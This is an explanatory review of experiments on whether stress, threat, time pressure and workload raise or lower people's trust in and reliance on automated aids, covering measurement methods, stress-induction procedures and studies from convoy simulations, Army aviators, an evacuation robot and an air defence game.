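# Does Stress or Threat Raise or Lower Trust in Automation?

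## What the studies mean by stress, threat, trust and reliance

An automated aid is a machine or program that advises a person or does part of a task for them, such as an autopilot, a collision alarm or a diagnostic program. People often use such aids when time is short or a mistake would be costly, and researchers have tested whether this pressure makes people rely on the aid more or less. Similar experiments have produced opposite results. In one simulated task, participants choose a route for a military convoy after an intelligence officer and an automated map recommend different routes. Lyons and Stokes (2011), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, found that people relied less on the officer's advice as the risk of attack rose, whereas Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (2016), in *In Automation We Trust?*, found that people who felt more at risk trusted the officer more.

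Some of this conflict may come from the different measures used. Lyons and Stokes scored the route people took, while Pearson and colleagues scored a questionnaire about how people felt towards each source. People's feelings about an aid and their use of it can change independently, and there are good reasons to expect this under pressure.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Reliance is the behaviour of following an automated aid's advice or leaving the task to it. Lee and See connect the two with a chain from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs (this alarm has been right nine times out of ten) shape an attitude (I trust it), which shapes an intention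 (I will act on the next alarm), which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

Pressure can affect any step in that chain. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or may judge that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's self-confidence (their estimate of how well they would do without the aid) also affect behaviour, so Lee and See warn against inferring trust directly from what people do.

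A simple model by Gao and Lee, which Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, set out, makes the point in one line. The preference for automation over manual control, P, equals trust minus self-confidence:

P = T − SC

Suppose a stressor lowers someone's trust from 7 to 6 on a ten-point scale and their self-confidence from 7 to 4. P, which is trust minus self-confidence, then rises from 0 to 2. Experimenters would correctly report that stress lowered trust if they used a questionnaire, or that it raised reliance if they used a log of decisions.

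Perceived risk can also affect reliance. In the model that *Trust Us* proposes, a person forms an intention to rely by weighing their attitude of trust against the risk they perceive. Someone might therefore stop following an aid they trust as much as ever because a mistake would now have worse consequences. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues report that trust and reliance generally rise and fall together, but the strength of the link varies so widely that a finding about one is weak evidence about the other.

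Trust itself has several sources. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed 127 studies from 2002 to 2013 and sorted the variation in trust into three layers:

- Dispositional trust is what a person brings along before meeting the aid: personality, beliefs, a general leaning towards or away from machines.
- Situational trust depends on the setting and on the person's state at that moment, including workload and emotion.
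- Learned trust comes from experience with the particular aid, above all from how well it has performed.

Stress belongs most obviously to the situational layer, but it can also affect the learned layer, because participants in a long session are still learning how often the aid errs. McGuire and Bernkopf (2023) designed their experiment in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* with this in mind. They argue that stress can impair people's ability to notice feedback and learn from it, so a stressed person might keep relying on an aid that performs worse than promised. If two groups differ on a trust questionnaire at the end of such a session, the questionnaire alone cannot show whether stress changed how people felt or what they had learned.

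### How experimenters score reliance

According to the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), most recent studies use a two-stage procedure in which the participant answers, sees the aid's advice, and answers again. Researchers need the first answer to tell whether the advice differed from what the participant already thought, because advice that agrees gives the participant nothing to accept or reject.

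Reliance is the share of disagreements in which the participant switches to the aid's answer. If a participant's first answer differs from the aid's on 40 of 100 trials, and the participant switches on 24 of those 40, reliance is 24 divided by 40, or 60%. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) calls this the switch rate, and McGuire and Bernkopf score reliance the same way.

Other scores give very different numbers for the same behaviour. The agreement fraction counts every final answer that matches the aid's, including those that matched from the start. If the participant sticks to the 60 shared answers, the agreement fraction is 84%. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which studied people receiving advice from several AI systems at once, reports the same kind of gap. On one task, when the systems all agreed, the agreement fraction averaged 0.94 and the switch fraction 0.67. A reader who compares an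 agreement fraction from one stress study with a switch fraction from another will see a difference in reliance that may not exist.

When the answer is a quantity, researchers often measure reliance by the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift towards the advice on a continuous scale. Researchers usually calculate it by dividing the distance the person moved by the distance between their first guess and the advice. Someone who first guesses 100, hears 140 from the aid and settles on 130 has moved 30 of a possible 40, which gives a weight of 0.75.

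Some experiments show participants the advice from the start, so they record no first answer to compare with the final one. For such data, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates acceptance by comparing people who saw the advice with a control group who did not. This gives a usable average for each case but doesn't show which people changed their minds.

The two-stage method scores only the trials where a person's first answer disagrees with the aid. In McGuire and Bernkopf's study, these made up 56% of trials on average. With 100 trials per person split between two aids, that left roughly 28 scored decisions per aid. Scoring only disagreements is a particular weakness in studies of stress, because the stressor can change which trials are scored. If stress makes people's first answers worse, they will disagree with the aid more often, and the aid will be right in a larger share of those disagreements.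 A higher switch rate might then reflect people's fair judgement that they are performing poorly.

### When more reliance is a mistake

Whether a reliance score of 60% is good or bad depends on the aid's reliability, the share of cases in which it is correct. If each question in the earlier example has two possible answers, either the person or the aid is right in each of the 40 disagreements. If the aid is right in 30 of them, a person who switches to its answer 24 times misses at least six correct answers. If the aid is right in only 10, at least 14 of those 24 switches replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

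*Adjust for Trust* therefore splits the score into over-reliance and under-reliance. Over-reliance is the share of disagreements with a wrong aid in which the person switches to the aid's answer, and under-reliance is the share of disagreements with a correct aid in which the person does not switch. If the aid is right in 30 cases and wrong in 10, and the 24 switches consist of 20 to correct advice and 4 to wrong advice, over-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 40%, and under-reliance is 10 out of 30, or 33%. The accuracy of final decisions, another common measure, cannot separate these two kinds of error.

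Parasuraman and Riley drew the same distinction in 1997, in terms the field still uses. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, and they name false alarms as a common cause. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

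Lee and See propose calibration as the remedy, meaning that a person's trust should match what the automation can do. A finding that stress increases reliance is therefore incomplete, because the same increase could correct a paper mill operator's disuse of automation or lead a ship's crew to rely on it too much and run aground. Studies that vary the aid's reliability, or at least report reliance on right and wrong advice separately, are more useful here than studies that report one overall rate.

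### What the studies do to people

Researchers have used at least six procedures to study stress or threat. These differ in how they work and in how carefully researchers confirm that they caused stress or threat.

| Procedure | What participants face | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | A few seconds to answer | Ratings of workload or stress; often none |
| Workload | A second task, or more to monitor | NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on perceived workload |
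| Money at stake | Pay that depends on correct answers | Often none |
| Imagined danger | A scenario, such as a convoy that may come under attack | A question or two about perceived risk; often none |
| Staged emergency | Alarms, smoke or a simulated accident | Questions afterwards; sometimes heart rate or skin conductance |
| Trier Social Stress Test | A speech and mental arithmetic before evaluators | Cortisol in saliva, an anxiety scale, heart rate |

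McGuire and Bernkopf object that time pressure may raise stress but "is not the same construct". A person with four seconds to answer may follow the aid because checking it would take ten, however calm they feel. Workload raises a similar problem, since a second task leaves less attention for checking the aid, even if it upsets no one. Money and imagined danger instead make a wrong answer matter more, which gives people a reason to think harder about whom to believe, possibly without any bodily stress.

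The Trier Social Stress Test, which Kirschbaum and colleagues introduced in 1993, comes closest to what physiologists mean by stress. In the version that *Cognitive appraisal modulates Theta Burst Stimulation effects on stress-reactive rumination and affect* describes, participants imagine that they have applied for a job. They prepare for three minutes, then speak for five minutes about their strengths to two people in white lab coats, who do not respond to friendliness. Then, without having been warned, they must count aloud backwards from 2081 in steps of 13 for five minutes, starting again whenever they make an error. The jury urges them to be faster and more accurate however well they do, a camera records them, and they do not know when the task will end. The stress comes mostly from being judged by others and lacking control.

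A placebo version keeps the talking and counting but removes the audience. In *Effects of acute psychosocial stress on cue‐reactivity, attentional bias and implicit associations*, for instance, control participants gave their talk alone in the room and counted in steps of 15. Comparing the two versions therefore isolates the social threat fairly well.

The standard way to check that people are stressed is to measure cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress. It reaches saliva with a delay, so researchers take several samples. Levels also vary with the time of day, which is why McGuire and Bernkopf tested nobody before noon. Cortisol was higher in their stressed group, averaging 0.26 and 0.27 in the last two samples, against 0.16 and 0.15 in the placebo group. Scores on the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, a questionnaire that includes a section on how anxious a person feels right now,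 rose by almost ten points in the stressed group and did not rise significantly in the other. Few studies of automated aids offer evidence this direct. But a group average hides people who did not respond to the procedure. *Little evidence for a role of facial mimicry* puts the share of adults who show a stress response to the Trier test at about 80%, so roughly one person in five in a "high stress" group may not be stressed in the intended sense.

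The Trier test is also limited here because its threat was over before participants worked with the aids, and was unrelated to the aids or the consequences of a wrong answer. McGuire and Bernkopf's participants finished the speech and the arithmetic, filled in an anxiety scale, and took a short reasoning test before using the aids. In the convoy task, the danger is part of the decision itself. Results from the two designs could easily differ even if both teams measured everything perfectly.

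Different measures of stress can also give conflicting results. The review *Coping with Stress in Athletes* cites an analysis of Trier studies in which only about 25% found a significant correlation between the cortisol response and self-reported stress. In *Validating Stress Induction for Spaceflight Scenarios*, Nicole, Giguère and colleagues assigned 120 people to time pressure alone, time pressure with a disturbing noise, or time pressure with social evaluation. Ratings of stress and workload, and breathing rate, were higher in stressful trials. Heart rate differed between the stressful and easy scenarios only in the group that faced social evaluation. A team that relied on heart rate alone would therefore have concluded that time pressure had no effect, despite the higher stress ratings.

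Researchers use skin conductance, which rises as people sweat, as a sign of emotional arousal. But Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* that a drop in skin conductance also goes with greater trust in automation. An experimenter who treats high conductance as evidence of both stress and low trust will therefore find that stress lowers trust, regardless of what participants think of the aid.

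Some studies ask people how much pressure they felt instead of applying any. Pearson and colleagues collected ratings of workload and risk after the convoy task, in the same sitting as the trust questionnaires. A link between high workload and low trust in such data could mean that a heavy workload made people wary of the map, or equally that people who doubted the map had to work harder.

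## The case that pressure makes people rely more on automation

Suppose a nurse uses a program that recommends drug doses. To check a recommendation, she has to look up the patient's weight and kidney results and work out the dose herself. She does this on a quiet shift, and sometimes she overrules the program. When three other patients are waiting, she accepts the dose without checking it. She may trust the program no more than before, but she relies on it more because she doesn't have the time and attention to check it.

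The main argument that pressure increases reliance on automation is that people under pressure check its advice less. A time limit or a second task leaves them less able to examine the advice, and stress may have the same effect by making careful thought harder. If people check less, they should accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice, because they can't tell which is which without checking.

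### How stress could make advice harder to reject

To overrule an aid sensibly, a person has to remember how it has performed, hold that in mind while comparing its answer with their own, and notice afterwards whether they were right. McGuire and Bernkopf point out that such decisions draw on the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that supports planning and attention, and that stress impairs this region. They therefore expected stressed people to decide more by intuition and to follow their aids more often.

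The best support they cite is a drug experiment by Margittai and colleagues (2016). Participants who received hydrocortisone, a synthetic form of cortisol, scored worse on the cognitive reflection task, a short test on which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In one well-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test taker has to work out the price of the ball. Most people first think of ten cents, but the answer is five. Because the researchers gave people a hormone and not a deadline or an extra task, lack of time is unlikely to explain the lower scores.

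The task didn't involve an automated aid, however, so the argument also requires that accepting an aid's advice be the intuitive response. This is plausible when people see the advice first. It is less obvious when they answer before seeing it, because their intuitive answer may be the one they have already given. Stressed people might then rely less on the aid, sticking to their first answer because reconsidering takes effort.

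Response times give the premise some support. McGuire and Bernkopf's participants had already committed to an answer when the advice appeared, yet they took longer to reject the advice than to switch to it. Switching may therefore have been easier, but rejecting the advice may also have taken longer because participants did so mainly on difficult cases.

Stress might also lower the standard people expect an aid to meet. In the conference poster *Effects of Time Pressure, Cognitive Anchoring, and Social Priming on Trust*, Sullivan (2021) concluded from an online investment game that stressed people adjust their criteria for a computer's performance more readily than others do. The poster's abstract gives no sample size or figures, so it adds little to the case.

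### Time limits

Rice and Keller (2009) tested time pressure directly and, according to McGuire and Bernkopf, found that it increased overall reliance on automation. The proposed explanation was that people who had to hurry switched to a more intuitive strategy.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also found that people relied more on AI advice under time pressure. The experiment was in computational pathology, where software helps to analyse images of tissue. The average weight of advice, which measures how far people move from their own estimate towards the aid's, was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.017), and differences between individuals can't explain it because the 28 people in this comparison worked under both conditions.

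The change was small, though. If a person's first estimate and the aid's were 50 points apart, a weight of 0.48 would move the person 24 points towards the aid, and a weight of 0.54 would move them 27. The study still supports the case, because people moved further towards the aid when they were short of time, even though they had their own estimates to fall back on. An average weight can't show whether the extra three points made their answers better or worse.

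As McGuire and Bernkopf point out, a time limit is not the same as stress, so neither result shows that stress increases reliance. The extra reliance may even be good judgement. Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases, while a person working alone gets 90 right with ten seconds for each case but only 60 with four seconds. To get the most cases right, a calm person who knew these figures would ignore the aid when they had ten seconds and follow it when they had four.

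Giving hurried people a poor aid can test whether they are using good judgement. If the aid in this example were right only half the time, the person would do better to trust their own hurried answers, which are right 60% of the time. Someone who weighs the aid's record against their own would stop following it, while someone who accepts advice because they have no time to examine it would continue. Experiments that use only a good aid can't distinguish between the two.

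The objection may not matter much to someone designing a cockpit or an emergency ward, because people there will face real deadlines and will check the automation less whether or not their cortisol has risen. But the objection limits what these experiments can show about stress. To show that stress itself increases reliance, researchers would have to stress people and then give them unlimited time to decide. McGuire and Bernkopf stressed people without setting a deadline for the decisions and found no overall increase in reliance.

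### Workload

A second task competes for attention even without a deadline. Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004) studied how task load and trust in automation affect people's ability to detect deception. Pearson and colleagues cite this study as finding that people relied more on automation when their workload was higher. A 2008 review by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens links heavy workload to complacency, in which operators stop closely monitoring an automated system even when it is unreliable.

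Some newer evidence comes from pilots. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 Army aviators at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. The aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours, completed four trials of about five minutes on a simulator, where they had to monitor systems, handle communications, track a target and manage resources all at once.

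Automation was available for every job. The aviators could turn it on themselves or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance fell below a set level. Ranes and colleagues call the first delegation and the second compliance. The automation was about 70% reliable in two trials and 90% in the other two. During each trial, the aviators rated their workload on a sliding scale.

Higher workload was associated with greater compliance. Workload ratings averaged 20.78 when the aviators followed the prompts, about 31% higher than the 15.85 average when they didn't. The association remained significant in a stricter analysis for outcomes that vary little, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.036). Ranes and colleagues interpret the compliance as a practical way for aviators to manage limited attention, which fits the argument that pressure reduces checking.

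The study can't show that workload caused the compliance, because the comparison uses the aviators' own ratings of how busy they felt. The simulator collected these ratings at intervals, so some may have come after the decision they are meant to explain. The experimenters also varied the difficulty of the trials by changing the order of easier and harder stretches. This had no significant effect on how much the aviators used automation, but every trial contained both kinds of stretch, so it was a weak test of high workload against low.

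In the same experiment, workload ratings had no relationship with the total time that automation was on (p = 0.957). How often the aviators turned it on themselves depended mainly on the task: 87% of trials for resource management, 75% for tracking, 37% for communications and 35% for system monitoring. The aviators may therefore have accepted help more readily when they were busy without leaving more of the work to the automation overall.

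Accepting that help was probably sensible in most cases. Task scores were about one point higher for each 10-percentage-point increase in the time that automation was on. The aviators also used the 70% and 90% reliable versions at similar rates, possibly because they didn't check how well each version performed. Ranes and colleagues suggest instead that the aviators considered both good enough. Neither the aviators' general inclination to trust technology nor their trust ratings after each trial predicted how much they used the automation. If workload did increase compliance, it may have done so without changing how the aviators felt about the system.

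### Danger in the convoy task

The convoy experiment by Lyons and Stokes avoids the problem with time limits because it varied the danger to the convoy. Forty participants each made decisions at several levels of risk. As the risk rose, they followed the automated map more and the intelligence officer less.

This result doesn't clearly follow from the argument that people check less under pressure. Following the officer would have been as easy as following the map, so a person who wanted to avoid effort had no particular reason to prefer either. In the version of the task Pearson and colleagues used later, the map showed where bombs had exploded and where insurgents were active, while the officer gave his recommendation in a video and drew on information the participant couldn't see. If the original task was similar, people who moved towards the map as the danger rose may have been checking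 more, because the map let them see evidence for themselves.

Pearson and colleagues also doubt that the officer's recommendations were consistent from one decision to the next. If they weren't, participants could have learned to distrust him for reasons unrelated to risk. In their own study of 126 students, perceived risk was unrelated to trust in the map, and students who reported a higher workload trusted it less. They measured trust, while Lyons and Stokes measured reliance, so both results could be correct. Still, the convoy task is only weak evidence that pressure makes people rely more on automation.

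### The robot in the staged fire

The most striking evidence comes from a Georgia Tech experiment in which people had reason to believe their building was on fire. Paul Robinette and his colleagues reported it in 2016 in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*.

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a press release from the same year, describes the procedure. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, and didn't tell them what the study was about. They asked each volunteer to follow a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

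The volunteers then completed a survey and read an article with the door closed, while the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red lights and pointing with white arms. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

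In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, including the half it had guided badly a few minutes earlier. *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner and colleagues, 2018) gives figures for all 42 volunteers. All 13 who had seen the robot perform well followed it, and 27 of the 29 who had seen it fail either followed it or stood beside it. Robinette gave a slightly different count to the trade publication R&D World: 37 followed the robot, two waited with it for instructions and three left by the marked exit. People began to question the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

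Several of the volunteers' comments fit the argument that people under pressure check less. Most said they had noticed the robot's earlier mistake, but many had not noticed the exit sign and had concentrated almost entirely on the robot. Wagner and colleagues suggest that adrenaline may have narrowed people's attention to the most obvious route. They also question whether this counts as trust, since people who see only one way out don't realise they have a choice. Another explanation, from Georgia Tech's release, is that the robot may have become an authority figure whom people were more willing to follow when time was short.

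All of these explanations hold only if the emergency made a difference, and the experiment can't show that it did, because all the volunteers faced the smoke and the alarm. The researchers varied the robot's behaviour, both before the emergency and, for some volunteers, during it. The results show that the robot's earlier mistakes made little difference to people in an emergency. To find out whether the emergency made people more willing to follow the robot, the researchers would also have needed to have it direct people to the back exit when there was no emergency.

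Many people would probably have followed it then too. The experimenters had asked the volunteers to follow the robot at the start of the session, and some may have assumed that the instruction still applied. The smoke was in the hallway they had come in by, so a robot pointing away from it may have seemed to be giving good advice. Some volunteers also said they didn't feel in immediate danger, and several explained the risk away as part of the experiment. The robot may simply have been their most obvious source of directions.

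People also defer to physical robots when there is no fire. Wagner and colleagues describe a study in which a robot waited outside a locked dormitory and asked people to let it in. Groups let it in about 70% of the time, and individuals did about 80% of the time when it looked like a food delivery robot. Of the 15 people who thought it might be carrying a bomb, 13 still let it in.

The group's own simulations come closest to a calm comparison. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked people online to find their way out of two virtual mazes. Before each maze, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. In one experiment, they could earn a $1 bonus for getting out quickly. In the other, the researchers told them to act as if they were in a real emergency and said they would survive only if they got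 out in time. The robot either led people straight to the exit or guided them badly, by taking a roundabout route or stopping in the wrong place.

| | Bonus for speed | Simulated emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 106 | 129 |
| Chose the robot for the first maze | 84.9% | 69.8% |
| Fall in use after good guidance | 17% | 3% |
| Fall in use after bad guidance | 30% | 50% |

When the researchers described the task as an emergency, fewer people chose the robot at the start, and more of those who chose it stopped using it after it failed. Many participants explained that they did not want to trust a machine with their lives. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if pressure made people rely more on automation. But the emergency description may not be the only cause, because in that experiment the researchers also used a robot with arms and an evacuation sign, called the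 maze a building, and gave people different examples of how others had done.

In both experiments, self-reported trust fell by 53% after bad guidance. People playing for a bonus often kept using a robot they said they didn't trust, and some said they did so because poor guidance was better than none or because they were curious. A researcher who recorded only their choices would have missed most of their loss of trust.

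Supporters of the case for greater reliance can fairly object that participants in the simulations decided whether to use the robot before they entered each maze and before the clock started. They were under no time pressure when they decided, and could think about the robot's record for as long as they liked. The volunteers in the smoke, by contrast, had to decide while an alarm was sounding.

But a later simulation weakens that reply. Its events were almost the same as in the staged fire. The robot got lost on the way to a meeting room, an emergency occurred, and the robot came back and offered to guide the person out. Wagner and colleagues report that people were much less willing to follow the robot if it had taken a roundabout route earlier. Both versions involved an emergency, so that alone can't explain why earlier mistakes mattered in the simulation but hardly mattered in the staged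 fire. Real smoke may have alarmed people more than a computer screen could, or people may find it harder to ignore a robot standing in front of them.

Wagner's group has since begun to build a virtual reality system for evacuation experiments. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) calls physical evacuation experiments daunting and says the effects of people's attitudes to automation, the reason for the emergency and how human the robot looks remain speculative. A virtual building would also make it practical to run the same evacuation with the alarm off.

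## The case that threat makes people trust automation less

A nurse with three patients waiting might accept a program's recommended drug dose without checking it. If the next patient is a premature baby, she will probably work out the dose herself and perhaps phone the pharmacist, even though the queue gets longer, because a small error could kill the baby. She is under more pressure than before, but she relies on the program less.

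The argument for lower trust depends on this difference between being busy and being in danger. While a busy person has less time to check an aid, someone facing a threat has more to lose if the aid is wrong and may be more alert to signs that it is. Some participants in the online maze experiments seem to have reasoned this way when they refused to trust a robot with their lives.

### Why danger might make people more careful

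Part of the argument is that checking a program's work becomes more worthwhile as mistakes become more expensive. Suppose a program is wrong in 2 of every 100 cases, and a check takes $1 worth of time and always catches the error. If a mistake costs $10, skipping the check loses an average of 20 cents per case, which is less than the check costs. If a mistake costs $1,000, the average loss rises to $20 per case, so checking is worthwhile. The user's trust in the program may be the same in both situations.

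This predicts that people will check the advice more often, but not that they will reject it, since the check will confirm the program's recommendation in 98 of 100 cases. Trust itself will fall only if danger changes how people see the aid, and some researchers think that emotion has this effect. Yang, Zhu and Rau (2026) argue in *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction* that stress and anxiety can make people more vigilant while impairing their thinking, which leaves them less willing to engage with technology. They compare this to the "fight or flight" response.

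Fear may also lower trust more than confidence raises it. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) cites earlier research in which anxiety and discomfort reduced trust disproportionately, while confidence increased it less and more slowly. If this holds generally, a few frightening minutes could undo trust built over months of uneventful use. According to the paper, however, such findings often come from settings like computer warnings and may not apply to something as fast-moving as automated driving.

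Vigilant users may also react to signs of fallibility that others would ignore. In *The Effects of Task Difficulty and Stress on Trust* (Monroe and Vangsness, 2022), people navigated mazes under time pressure with a GPS-like navigation aid. They were slightly less likely to follow an aid that corrected itself. An attentive user can infer from a correction that the earlier directions were wrong, even though the new ones are better. The result fits the argument from vigilance, but it doesn't show that time pressure made people react more strongly to the correction.

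The case for greater reliance also starts from the idea that stress impairs thinking, but it reaches the opposite conclusion. Both outcomes are possible because someone too alarmed to evaluate an aid can easily follow its recommendation or ignore it and do the job the way they already know. Following the robot was the obvious choice in the staged fire, but a pilot with a hand on the controls can fly manually instead. The case for lower trust is therefore most convincing where people have a practised alternative to the aid and can switch to it quickly.

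The alternative to automation may be another person. Pearson and colleagues open their paper with the 2002 collision of a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane. The automated systems on board told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilot who should have climbed instead obeyed an air traffic controller, who told him to descend and was apparently unaware of the other plane's path. The accident shows that turning to a human is not always the cautious choice, but it can't show that danger made the pilot prefer a human, since he may have routinely obeyed controllers.

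### An experiment with $50 at stake

The experiment that researchers cite most directly for this view appears in *The Influence of Risky Conditions on Trust in Autonomous Systems* (2017). Kelly Satterfield and three colleagues gave people real money and threatened to take some of it back. Shaw, one of the team, describes the experiment in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (2022), his final report on a US Air Force grant.

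Thirty participants each received $50 before playing a seven-minute air defence game. The researchers set a minimum score and randomly assigned people to lose either $10 (low risk) or $40 (high risk) if they fell below it. They chose $40 because earlier research suggested that people need about that much at stake before losses weigh on them more than gains.

In the game, enemy aircraft flew towards a no-fly zone. Each participant controlled four drones and guarded one zone, while an automated partner controlled another four and guarded a second zone. Participants could also send their drones into the partner's zone to destroy enemies there. The researchers counted these interventions as a sign of low trust.

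The points system discouraged people from intervening without good reason:

| What happens | Red enemy | Orange enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Participant destroys it in the yellow zone | +50 | +25 |
| Partner destroys it in the green zone | +50 | +25 |
| Participant destroys it in the green zone | +30 | +15 |
| It reaches the no-fly zone | −30 | −15 |

Suppose a red enemy enters the partner's zone, and the partner has a probability *p* of destroying it. Leaving it to the partner earns 50 points with probability *p* and loses 30 points otherwise, so the average result is:

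50p − 30(1 − p) = 80p − 30

If the participant is certain to destroy the enemy and has nothing better to do, intervening earns 30 points. A participant who wanted the most points should therefore have intervened only when 80*p* − 30 was less than 30, which means when *p*, the partner's chance of success, was below 0.75. The threshold is the same for orange enemies, because all their point values are halved.

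Real participants sometimes miss. If a participant destroys the enemy with probability *q*, and a miss lets it through, intervening earns 30q − 30(1 − q), or 60q − 30, points on average. This is better than leaving the enemy to the partner only if *p* is below three-quarters of *q*. For someone who hits 80% of the time, the threshold for *p* falls from 75% to 60%. It falls further if sending a drone to the left leaves a gap on the right, where stopping a red enemy earns 50 points and missing it loses 30.

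The high-risk group intervened in the partner's zone more often than the low-risk group, as the researchers had predicted. Shaw concludes that operators may rely too little on automation when risk is high and add needlessly to their own workload.

### Distrust or extra effort

The calculation above doesn't include the amount of money at stake. Both groups played with the same points system, so the threshold for intervening was the same whether they stood to lose $10 or $40. Something about the participants must therefore explain why the high-risk group intervened more.

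They may have trusted the partner less. With $10 at stake, a person might guess that the partner stops 80% of enemies, but with $40 at stake, the same person might dwell on its failures and guess 60%. The threshold is between these estimates, so the lower estimate would be enough to make the person intervene.

But the high-risk group may just have worked harder. Suppose that taking over one enemy raises a participant's chance of keeping the money by 5 percentage points. Taking over is then worth 50 cents to someone who could lose $10, and $2 to someone who could lose $40. If both would pay $1 to avoid the extra work, only the second will intervene, even if they have the same opinion of the partner.

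The two explanations predict different results in the participant's own zone. People who work harder should let fewer enemies through on both sides of the screen, while those who distrust the partner should shift their attention to its side, perhaps at the expense of their own. Shaw reports that fewer enemies reached the no-fly zone in the high-risk group overall, which fits extra effort at least as well as distrust. A questionnaire could also have helped separate the explanations. The team planned to use subjective measures of trust as well as the count of interventions, but Shaw reports no results from the subjective measures.

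Some interventions may also have been good judgement. More enemies got through the partner's zone than through the participant's, so people had reason to think the partner needed help. They could also wait to see how each attack developed. For example, a partner might usually stop 90% of enemies but have no drone near one that has almost crossed the green zone. Its chance of stopping that enemy may be only 20%, and a participant with a drone close by should take the shot. That shot would be a correct response to what is on the screen, so it shouldn't be counted as distrust of the partner.

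Shaw describes the high-risk group's performance as superior because the group let fewer enemies through, but it did not score significantly higher. Both can be true because participants lose points when they take over enemies that the partner would have destroyed. For example, if ten red enemies enter the partner's zone and the partner would destroy eight of them, a participant who leaves all ten to the partner earns 8 × 50 − 2 × 30, or 340 points. A participant who takes over eight, including the two that would have got through, and leaves the other two to the partner earns 8 × 30 + 2 × 50, which is also 340 points. Stopping the two extra enemies gains 120 points, but taking over the other six loses 20 points each, which cancels the gain.

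If something like this happened, the high-risk group's interventions were wasted effort under the game's rules, because the researchers had told participants to earn as many points as possible. In a real air defence, where the aim is to keep enemies out, the same behaviour would have been a success. The claim that people relied too little on the partner therefore depends on the points system and on how reliable the partner was. Shaw doesn't state the partner's success rate, so we can't tell whether it was above the threshold.

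With only 30 participants, the lack of a significant difference in scores is also weak evidence that intervening brought no benefit. Comparing how many people in each group kept their money would have been informative, since that was what they stood to lose.

Satterfield's dissertation, *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation* (2016), describes two studies. One, which appears to be the $50 experiment, tested whether people trust an autonomous teammate less when the risk is high. The other tested whether people's experience with the automation changes the effect of risk. Satterfield called the findings on risk "mixed", but the results supported her prediction that trust falls when people see the automation fail during training. Citing only the 2017 experiment makes the evidence on risk look more consistent than it does in the dissertation.

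### Turning to a human source

In the air defence game, participants' only alternative to the automation was to do the work themselves. In the convoy task, people can turn to the intelligence officer instead of the map.

Pearson and colleagues gave an online version of the task to 126 undergraduates, who took part for course credit. Each student made one decision. The map showed three routes without recommending one, and the researchers treated the route with the fewest past bombings and the least enemy territory nearby as the map's choice. The officer recommended a second route in a 30-second video, and nobody recommended the third. After choosing, the students answered 11 questions about their trust in the map and 20 about their trust in the officer. They also rated their workload and answered one question about how risky the situation felt.

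The researchers then used regression to estimate how closely each factor was related to trust while holding the others constant. Students who reported more workload trusted the map less (β = −0.25, p = 0.005). A student whose workload rating was one standard deviation above average tended to rate their trust in the map a quarter of a standard deviation lower. Students who felt more at risk trusted the officer more (β = 0.23, p = 0.004), but perceived risk did not predict trust in the map.

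A general tendency to trust others was a better predictor in both cases, with coefficients of 0.33 for the map and 0.50 for the officer. Together, all the factors explained 23% of the variation in trust in the map and 33% in trust in the officer.

The result for the officer is the best evidence in this study that people in danger turn to a human. It is weaker evidence that they turn away from machines, because students who felt more at risk did not trust the map less. Pearson and colleagues also don't report testing whether perceived risk was linked significantly more strongly to trust in the officer than to trust in the map. One link can be significant and the other not, even when the difference between them could be due to chance.

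Students' sense of danger may not have caused their greater trust in the officer either. The researchers varied only the order in which students saw the map and the video, not how dangerous or demanding the task was. Some students probably took the scenario more seriously than others, and those who vividly pictured a convoy in a hostile city might have both rated the danger higher and found the officer more convincing than those who clicked through for course credit.

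The paper's more detailed results are compatible with this explanation. Students who felt more at risk trusted the officer more and also rated him higher on ability, benevolence and integrity. People in danger might well want to believe that their adviser is competent, but it is less clear why danger alone would make him seem kinder and more honest.

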